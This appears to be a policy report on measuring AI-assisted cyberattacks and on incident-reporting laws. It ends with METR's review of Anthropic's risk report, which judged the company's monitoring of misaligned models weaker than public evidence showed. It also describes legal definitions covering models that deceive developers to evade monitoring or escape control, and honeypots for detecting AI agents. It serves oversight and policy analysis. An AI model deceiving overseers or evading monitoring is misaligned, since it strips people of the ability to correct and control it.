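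Security experts told Bloomberg that the hackers may have used AI of their own to research targets and deceive employees, citing the greater complexity and precision of recent attacks. Constantin (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this, although the article's headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, presents it as fact. Sophistication is weak evidence of AI use, as it is of an attacker's identity, because it can have other explanations. North Korean hackers have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years and could have improved through practice.

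The speed of the theft is no more conclusive, because a script without AI would be fast enough. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told Axios that the transactions were too fast and numerous for a person to have approved each one, and that "it had to have been done by a computer" (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, looked at the laundering, in which the money moved to a new wallet about every 25 seconds. Robinson thought it was probably an automated process with human oversight, not the work of an AI agent.

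Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that, apart from the use of Binance's own AI, every step of the theft was familiar and "None of it required a model". This is a good reason not to treat the theft as proof of what AI can do for hackers. It does not show that the hackers worked without AI, since a fake recruiter can use a model to write messages that a person could also have written.

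Records from Binance's internal AI tool, if they survive, could show what the attackers did with it. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers destroyed tools and traces as they went, so evidence about their use of their own AI tools would probably have to come from an AI provider's logs or the attackers' computers. Until such evidence emerges, an incident database should record the two uses separately, with the use of the victim's AI marked "reported" and the attackers' use of their own marked "unknown".

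### Forensic tests and decoys

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* urges governments and charitable funders to pay for better forensic tools that look for signs of AI use in the logs and files an attack leaves behind. Investigators need to know a tool's error rates to judge how much weight to give its results. If a test flags 90% of AI-run intrusions and 5% of all others, a positive result multiplies the odds of AI use by 18. An investigator who had put the chance that AI ran the intrusion at one in ten would then put it at two in three. That would help an investigation, but it would not justify announcing AI use as a fact.

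Researchers could measure these error rates by hiring security testers to break into copies of the same network. Some would work by hand, some with ordinary scripts and some with AI agents, and analysts would try to identify which method each tester used from the logs alone. Including ordinary scripts is essential because a method of detecting AI that only distinguishes fast attacks from slow ones might wrongly attribute the Binance laundering to an AI agent. The analysts should also judge each stage of an intrusion separately, since an attacker may use AI for some stages and not others.

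The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the test wrongly flagged five of 100 intrusions that did not involve AI, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A positive result might then multiply the odds that AI was used by anywhere from 8 to 45. Researchers would also have to repeat the work as models changed, and the results would probably overstate how well the test works on real attackers who try to hide their use of AI.

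Honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies. Legitimate users have no reason to visit a honeypot, so almost any activity there is suspicious. A honeypot built to recognise AI agents could include a written question. A simple script would ignore the question, a language model would answer within seconds, and a person would take longer. This test would work equally well on open-weight models because it relies on the visitor's behaviour and doesn't need a provider's records.

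Most visitors to a decoy computer are probably simple scanning programs, so even a very small error rate could badly distort the count of AI agents, as it can in a survey of rare misuse. Researchers could estimate the error rate by sending their own scripts and agents to the decoy.

Decoys on the open internet would also mainly attract attackers who scan for any weak target. A spy agency that had chosen 30 organisations in advance would have little reason to visit those decoys, so the organisations would need to place decoys inside their own networks.

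## Whether AI has increased the number and harm of cyberattacks

Even perfect forensic work on one attack would not show whether AI has made attacks more common. In autumn 2026, authorities in two countries reported a sharp rise in attacks and linked it to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. But the NCSC gave no count, and the Japanese figures do not record whether AI was involved.

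### What the autumn figures include

The British announcement, in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), relies on reports from organisations in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for security testing that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC named six of these frameworks, which suggests that investigators recognised particular tools rather than just inferring AI use from the speed of an attack. If so, this is fairly good evidence that attackers used AI more, although the total number of attacks may not have risen.

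The frameworks are also easy to detect, which can raise the number of known attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and victims notice 30% of them. If the attackers switch to AI tools that are easier to detect and victims notice 60%, the number of known attempts doubles from 300 to 600, although the attackers still make 1,000 attempts a month.

The NCSC's earlier statements were more cautious. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, experts still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These statements are compatible with a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, because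 attackers may have been replacing older tools with AI. Some reports may also have reached the agency late.

The NCSC does publish a count of the most serious incidents. It handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate then held fairly steady between October 2025 and the agency's 2026 conference. Serious incidents more than doubled before the frameworks drew attention, then levelled off while AI models kept improving. This counts against a simple link between better models and the number of serious attacks, though the count would not show a rise in smaller ones.

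Japan's more detailed figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily averages below are calculated from its monthly totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting more than 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
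| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The commission counted reports that businesses sent to it directly, including reports of leaks that may not have happened. It left out government bodies and industries that report through other ministries, such as finance and telecoms. The figures are preliminary and are based on the date of the report, not the date of the attack.

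One attack can also produce several reports, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both file one. On 13 November, an attack on a single Japanese service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 filed from April to mid-October.

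The commission's total of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the total counts many people more than once. It is also a poor measure of harm, since a leaked password may harm its owner far more than a leaked email address.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. In October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged it highly likely that attackers had used AI to find targets and break in. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the office saw attackers search Japanese websites exhaustively and steal personal data soon after getting in, though ordinary scripts can do much of this too.

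In November the office added a better reason to suspect AI. Attackers were combining several flaws that conventional security checks had rated as fairly low risk, according to *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認* (梅林, 2026). This takes more judgement than running a simple script. But the office also found companies running outdated software or leaving known flaws unrepaired, which attackers could have broken into without AI.

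### How reports can double without more attacks

An attack enters the statistics as AI-assisted only if the victim notices it, somebody reports it, and somebody recognises the AI:

reported AI-assisted attacks = true AI-assisted attacks × share detected × share of those reported × share of reports in which AI is recognised

Suppose there are 10,000 AI-assisted attacks a year. Victims detect half of them and report 20% of those, which makes 1,000 reports. If investigators recognise AI in 20% of the reports, the official count is 200. If better tools let them recognise it in 40% the next year, the count doubles to 400, although the number of attacks is the same. If publicity also raises the share of detected attacks that victims report from 20% to 30%, the count reaches 600.

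Better recognition of AI's involvement cannot explain the Japanese increase, because the commission counts reports whether or not AI was involved. More reporting could explain part of it. A minister spoke publicly about the leaks on 6 October, ministries agreed on 8 October to warn the industries they oversee, and the government warned businesses on 9 October. In response, some companies may have checked their systems and found older breaches.

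But this can explain only a limited increase in reports. Reports per day rose about fivefold between September and early October. If companies had been detecting and reporting 40% of breaches in September, a rise to 100% would have multiplied the reports by only 2.5. The remaining doubling would have to come from more breaches, or from more companies reporting the same ones. Very large breaches are also hard to keep quiet, and the commission received 22 reports of them in 16 days, compared with five in all of September. There probably was a real increase in Japan, but its size will remain uncertain until the commission publishes the number of separate attacks and when they began.

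Other counts also rose, but by different amounts. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents for all of October, 138% more than in September but less than a quarter of the commission's figure for half the month. A private survey that Jiji Press describes found 237 breaches in November. A third count, in ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026), reached a record in the first ten months of 2026 but covers only listed companies and their subsidiaries.

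### How many attacks nobody reports

Often only the victim, and perhaps a security firm it hired, knows that an attack took place. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that most attacks never become public and that many victims do not investigate deeply enough to find out whether AI was involved. A surge in attacks can make this worse. In December 2026, some security companies were turning clients away because they lacked the staff (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). If fewer victims can get a proper investigation, the recorded number of AI-assisted attacks could fall while the true number rises.

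The same article on visibility cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, but gives no date. The figure appears to come from a 2015 Justice Department web page for victims of financial fraud, which the FBI cited in its 2016 internet crime report. That page estimated how many fraud victims go to the police. If so, the figure is more than ten years old and does not describe hacked companies.

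It should therefore not be used to correct a count from 2026. If the true share of crimes reported were 15%, 1,000 reports would represent about 6,700 crimes. If it were from 10% to 30%, they could represent between 3,300 and 10,000. A trend is even harder to correct, because the share may change from year to year, especially when a government introduces a duty to report.

### AI's contribution to different types of attack

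Bengio and colleagues judge separately how much AI contributed to each type of cyberattack. To do this, they compare trends between 2024 and 2025 with what models can do and with reports of attackers using them.

| Type of attack | Trend, mostly from industry reports | Judgement of AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Attacks on login identities up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
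| Influence operations | Continued at a high level | Likely contributed |
| Stealing data and passwords | Attempts to steal passwords up 23%; volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families up 92.7% | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks | Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

These grades express confidence that AI contributed, or its rough importance, and none gives the share of an increase that AI caused.

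The judgement on data theft has an important exception, because Bengio and colleagues think some of the attackers would probably not have acted without AI. Their attacks all add to the total, whereas a skilled gang that uses AI to save time might have attacked the same victims anyway. AI could therefore be a minor cause of data theft overall and still be the reason for every attack by one group of newcomers.

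The table is also likely to understate AI's present role. When Bengio and colleagues wrote it, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish, and they described attack agents as unreliable over long sequences of steps. The Japanese breaches of autumn 2026 were mostly data thefts, where they had judged AI's contribution to be limited. An earlier NCSC forecast, that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027, fits the new pattern better. It deserves some credit for predating the breaches, though any large rise in attacks on old flaws would have fitted it.

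### The claim that most ransomware uses AI

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to attackers who used AI. This was widely repeated as a claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks.

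The share of attacks carried out by criminal groups that use AI can be much larger than the share in which AI was used. Suppose groups that have used AI carry out 800 of 1,000 attacks, or 80%, but use it in only one in 20 of their attacks. AI then played a part in 40 attacks, or 4% of the total.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who follows ransomware groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for listing almost every major group as an AI user, including Emotet, which had been inactive for years. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, wrote in Tech Monitor that MIT and Safe Security had temporarily withdrawn the paper after researchers challenged its method. The 80% figure is not a reliable estimate of AI's role in ransomware.

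Sancho argued that known cases of AI-assisted ransomware were exceptions, because the most capable gangs had their own developers and years of experience. Attackers who relied on a commercial model could lose access at any time, and those who ran their own would have to accept a weaker one. This was a reasonable account of 2025, but the point about weaker models is now less convincing, because Martin reports that the NCSC now finds attackers combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models".

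Verizon's 2026 breach report instead used data from an AI provider. With such data, analysts do not have to infer AI use from a group's reputation, but the data cover malicious requests, which may not have led to breaches. To find the share of breaches that involved AI, analysts would have to start with a representative set of breaches and look for matching activity in several providers' logs.

Even that share would include attacks that the criminals would have launched anyway, so estimating how many attacks AI caused requires a comparison with what would have happened without it.

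### Comparing attacks that AI helps more and less

One way to make the comparison is to find a type of attack that AI barely helps and use its growth as a guide to what would have happened without AI:

effect of AI = growth in attacks that AI helps ÷ growth in attacks that it does not help

Suppose phishing attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,800 in a year, while attacks of a type that AI does not help rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If phishing would have grown at the same rate as the other type without AI, there would have been about 1,200 phishing attacks. AI therefore added an estimated 600, increasing the total by a factor of 1.5.

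The estimate is sound only if the two types were growing at similar rates before attackers had useful AI, detection and reporting changed equally for both, and attackers did not switch from one type to the other. If AI led them to replace 200 attacks of the second type with 200 phishing attacks, the counts would change from 1,000 each to 1,200 phishing attacks and 800 of the second type. The formula would again give a factor of 1.5, although the total number of attacks had not changed.

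An unaffected type is hard to find. Data theft would be a poor choice because Bengio and colleagues think AI contributed a little there too, so the comparison would make AI's effect on phishing look too small. Leaks that involve no attacker, such as lost documents and misdirected emails, could at least help separate a rise in hacking from a rise in reporting. If Japanese companies also reported far more of these leaks in October, the government's warnings had probably made them readier to report. If those reports stayed level, the case for a real rise in attacks would be stronger.

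### Before and after a change in access

A second design compares attacks just before and just after developers release a powerful model. This works only if attackers adopt the model within a short, known period and nothing else that affects attacks changes at the same time. The comparison should use the dates attacks began, because reports can arrive weeks later.

Comparing attack numbers before and after a single model release is unlikely to show clearly whether the release had an effect. Suppose attacks average 100 a week, with a standard deviation of 30, and each week's number is independent of the last. Comparing the four weeks before a release with the four weeks after would reliably detect only an increase of about 60%. Combining data from ten releases would lower that threshold to about 19%. But leading models now come out so often that the weeks after one release are also the weeks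 before the next. Four came out during the eight-week biology trial in Cambridge.

Restrictions on access could provide a cleaner test, because attacks should fall when attackers lose a tool they depend on. When a provider shuts down a reseller with many criminal customers, researchers could compare later attacks by those customers with attacks by similar groups that kept their access. They would need records from both the provider and the victims to connect accounts with attacks. If the customers quickly moved to an open-weight model, the study would measure only the effect of losing one supplier, and AI's total effect could be much larger. The release of a model with strict safeguards would not provide the same test, because attackers who never had the model lose nothing.

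### What insurers' claims could add

Companies have a reason to tell their insurer about an attack they would rather keep secret, because they want the insurer to pay. Insurers also know how many policies they have sold and how much each attack cost, so they can measure the rate of attacks and the harm separately. If an insurer with 10,000 policies receives 200 claims averaging $500,000 one year and 300 averaging $250,000 the next, successful attacks have risen by half while total losses have fallen from $100 million to $75 million.

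Insurance claims can show trends in cyberattacks only if the policies stay comparable. An insurer that raises its deductible from $50,000 to $100,000 will stop receiving claims for many small attacks. One that starts selling to hospitals may receive more claims because hospitals are more attractive targets. Researchers would therefore need the terms of each policy and some information about the customer, preferably from several insurers.

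Claims data would also tend to miss the organisations most at risk. Insurers often require basic protections such as backups and a second login step, and the NCSC thinks good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw. Insurers might therefore see little change even if attacks on uninsured small companies multiplied.

Insurance claims alone would not separate the effect of AI from other causes, but researchers could use them as data for either of the other two study designs. Insurers would first have to mark which claims came from the same attack. Otherwise, a single breach like the one at KARTE could look like a sudden increase of more than 2,000 attacks.

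## What the law requires companies and victims to report

In early December 2026, few of the laws that would require companies to report AI incidents or cyberattacks were in force. California's law covers developers of the largest AI models, and the European Union has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, and the main US rule on reporting cyberattacks was still under White House review in November. None of these rules would produce a count of ordinary AI-enabled fraud.

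### What each rule requires

| Rule and status | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same developers, if the model is developed or used in New York | The same incidents | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
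| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular totals required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers of those systems | A serious incident with a known or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No regular totals required |
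| US cyber incident law, CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Organisations that run critical infrastructure | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for payments | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymised quarterly findings |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. The second is a loss of control that kills or injures anyone, and the third is unauthorised access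 to a model's parameters that does so. The fourth, which is the only one that requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Late amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company would therefore have no duty to report the theft of a leading model's parameters if nobody was hurt.

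Developers must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All developers above the computation threshold must report, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

New York uses the same four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the reporting period begins as soon as a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, which could be much later. New York's maximum fine also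 rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to developers outside the EU that offer their models there. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

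The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance harder than expected. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so the reporting duty covers almost no systems until then.

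The same amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Union's explanation of the ban lists ways of tracking and reporting misuse among the safeguards a provider could adopt, but it includes no request to count how often users try to make such images. Governments will need a count to find out whether the ban worked, though it can be reasonable to impose a ban without one.

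For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its detailed rules are not yet in force. CISA proposed them in April 2024, and industry objected strongly. The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final version and a later target of May 2026, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes the public meetings CISA held on the proposal in June as a sign that the rule may be taking shape. The White House received the final rule on 1 October and was still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

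### Which misuse the rules would record

The table shows how each rule applies to an ordinary scam, a request for dangerous biological help that a provider blocked, and a network intrusion in which investigators suspect AI was used but have not confirmed it.

| Rule | AI-assisted scam | Blocked biology request | Intrusion with suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Almost never |
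| EU, general-purpose models | Only if the harm is serious | No | Only if the harm is serious and the developer learns of its model's role |
| EU, high-risk systems | Rarely, since scammers seldom need such a system | No | Rarely |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Only if it leads to a qualifying incident at a covered organisation | No | Yes, if the intrusion is serious enough, though the AI use may go unrecorded |

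Fraud falls far below the American thresholds. The $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would not have reached California's $1 billion threshold even if a single incident had caused all of them. The average loss in those complaints was about $40,000, so a fraudster would need about 25,000 victims to reach the threshold. A report is also required only if the model runs the scheme without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who supervised it closely could exceed the threshold without triggering one.

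Fake sexual images, however many there were, would not meet the American definition unless they led to deaths, serious injuries or enormous property losses. The EU's broader definition might cover some cases as breaches of fundamental rights, depending on how regulators interpret it, but a developer could report them only if it learned that its model had made the images.

For biology, the laws require a report only after the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent has occurred. Anthropic's September 2026 report included a virus researcher whose requests its safeguards had blocked. The company published the case voluntarily, and nothing in it suggests the kind of harm that would have required a report in California or the EU. A regulator relying on mandatory reports would therefore learn nothing about attempts until one succeeded. Even then, a developer could argue that the attack fell outside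 California's law, which does not count information available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Settling that argument would require comparing the model's information with what is on the internet, which has proved difficult in uplift studies.

Another requirement in SB 53 may add more to the evidence on biological uplift. When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets or details that would threaten public safety if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This should make it harder for a company to release a model without disclosing a worrying test result. But a summary may leave out details that readers need to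 judge a trial, such as how much time participants had.

Two of the cyberattacks described earlier show how hard the American definitions are to meet. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers broke into only a handful of organisations, and people approved the main steps. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance was large enough, but a developer would have to report it only after discovering that its model had carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight. In New York, having good reason to believe this would also require a report. Suspicion based on the speed or sophistication of the theft would not be enough.

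CIRCIA would cover many more intrusions because it requires victims to report them. A hospital or power company would report a serious attack whether or not the attacker used AI. But the report may not show whether AI was involved, and none of the laws requires anyone to match victims' reports with AI developers' records.

Records of AI misuse and reports of attacks would at least be easier to match if they used the same terms. On 9 November, CISA introduced a reporting form that describes attackers' activity in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of techniques that Guru and colleagues used to classify Anthropic's 832 banned accounts. Analysts could therefore check whether techniques that become more common in banned accounts also become more common in attacks on victims. A match would be weak evidence of AI's influence, because attackers can use every technique in the catalogue without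 AI.

### The first figures are still to come

California has an online portal where developers and the public can report incidents, described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The state had published no totals by early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report yearly to the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028.

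California's first total may well be zero, because the definitions cover such rare events. A zero would be good news about catastrophes, but it would not measure common misuse or even show that reportable incidents are extremely rare. If three incidents happened a year on average and developers reported every one, there would still be about a 5% chance of a year with no reports. If developers discovered and reported only half of them, the chance would be the same with an average of six incidents a year.

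Incidents are harder to discover when they involve open-weight models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul's memorandum on signing the original New York law in December 2025 said that a developer reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but it means the reports will be least informative about open-weight models.

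### A common form for AI incidents

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make incident reports comparable. It has 29 criteria, a few of them mandatory. The criteria cover what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, and which AI system was involved. Using the framework is voluntary, and countries can add questions to suit their own laws. Like the OECD's news monitor, it distinguishes incidents from hazards. A country could record a blocked attempt to use AI for dangerous biology as a hazard, a category that the American laws mostly lack.

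Shared definitions matter when adding two countries' figures together. Suppose one country records 300 cases, of which 180 are hazards and 120 involve actual harm. Another counts only actual harm and records 200 cases, 80 of which also appear in the first country's records. Adding the totals gives 500, but there were only 240 separate cases of harm.

Agreement on what counts as harm would remove the hazards from that total but not the duplicates. California and New York have nearly identical definitions, so one incident could appear in both states' reports. Both publish only anonymised totals, so readers could not tell whether an incident had been counted twice. The states could solve this by giving each incident a shared reference number, which need not reveal the company's name.

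A change in who receives reports can also distort a trend. California may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule does not send reports to the state. If many developers did so, the number of reports California receives could fall even if the number of incidents did not. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

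### Arguments over mandatory reporting

Opponents most often object to the burden of reporting. CISA's proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Mascellino reports that many organisations that commented asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with existing federal rules. A utility may already have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*), and this can take staff away from restoring service.

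That argument is good support for a single form but a weaker case against reporting. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Incident reporting places little burden on AI developers because the laws cover few companies and very rare events. Their more serious complaint is that each state may set different rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's 72-hour deadline adds another state standard while the Trump administration is seeking a single federal law.

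Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. Legislators have partly addressed this concern. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, and New York's law gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Companies that report voluntarily to CISA can also have their information protected from disclosure. But neither state's law expressly prevents a court from using an incident report in a lawsuit brought on other grounds. Stronger protection would probably encourage fuller reports, but it would also make it harder for victims who need the information to prove their case.

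The hardest objection to answer is that early reports may be unreliable. Three days after an intrusion, a victim may not know how the attackers got in, let alone whether they used AI. Check Point Research's analysts at first mistook VoidLink for the work of a team, even though they had the malware to examine. California and New York allow developers to correct an early report but do not require them to, so something a company learns three months later may never reach the regulator.

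Many answers to a yes-or-no question about AI use would be guesses. A better form would allow "unknown", ask what evidence supports any other answer, and require an update once the investigation ends. If 100 of 1,000 victims had evidence that AI was used, 200 had evidence against it and 700 did not know, the true share of cases involving AI could still be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The regulator could narrow that range by paying specialists to investigate a random sample of the 700.

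Mandatory reports can also be too numerous to interpret. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. In 2025, Amazon's scan of training data accounted for most of the national hotline's AI-related reports. The requirement helped get serious material reported to the hotline, but the total was useless as a measure of AI misuse.

Japan's experience with breach reports is more encouraging. Businesses send their reports to one regulator, so the regulator could publish monthly figures that showed the autumn surge within weeks. Without the reports, the government would have had to judge the surge from news stories and victims' voluntary disclosures. A better form could reduce the double counting and include a question about AI use.

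Companies and victims cannot report incidents they don't notice, even when the law requires reporting. A reporting duty may even discourage companies from looking, since a developer that monitors its customers less will find fewer incidents. California and New York require large developers to explain how they identify critical incidents, so regulators can question those methods, but neither state sets a minimum standard for monitoring customers.

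Common misuse would be easier to measure with yearly totals than with a separate report for every scam. A developer could report how many accounts were active, how many it banned for each type of misuse, and any changes to its rules or detection methods. It should already have most of this information, so reporting it would take little extra work. New York's new office has the power to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and it could try to require these totals by regulation. Developers might object that fraud has little to do with a law about catastrophic risk, in which case the legislature would have to add the requirement.

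## Sharing data among companies, governments and researchers

Yearly totals from AI companies would be more useful if outsiders could check them. Each company counts its own bans, runs most of its own safety tests and chooses which cases to publish. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, showed how much this can matter when it reviewed a safety report by Anthropic after reading material the company had left out of the public version.

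### What the public version left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed this argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do that much damage, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

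Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since publishing any that showed its monitoring failing could have helped someone evade it. But those examples are also the most likely to worry a reader, so removing them can make a report too reassuring even if the rest is true. Someone who has only the public version can't tell how large this effect is. A government should therefore treat a company's published account of its own safeguards as incomplete, and ask whether any outsider has seen what was left out.

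This was a single review of one company, and it concerned how models behave rather than how customers misuse them. A second review found a similar difference on another subject. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

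Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Every outside review should include a statement like this so that readers know whether the published evidence is enough to support the verdict.

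A review's value also depends on the reviewer's rights. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it did neither and asked only for minor changes. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working with almost the same access as its own risk team. The company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

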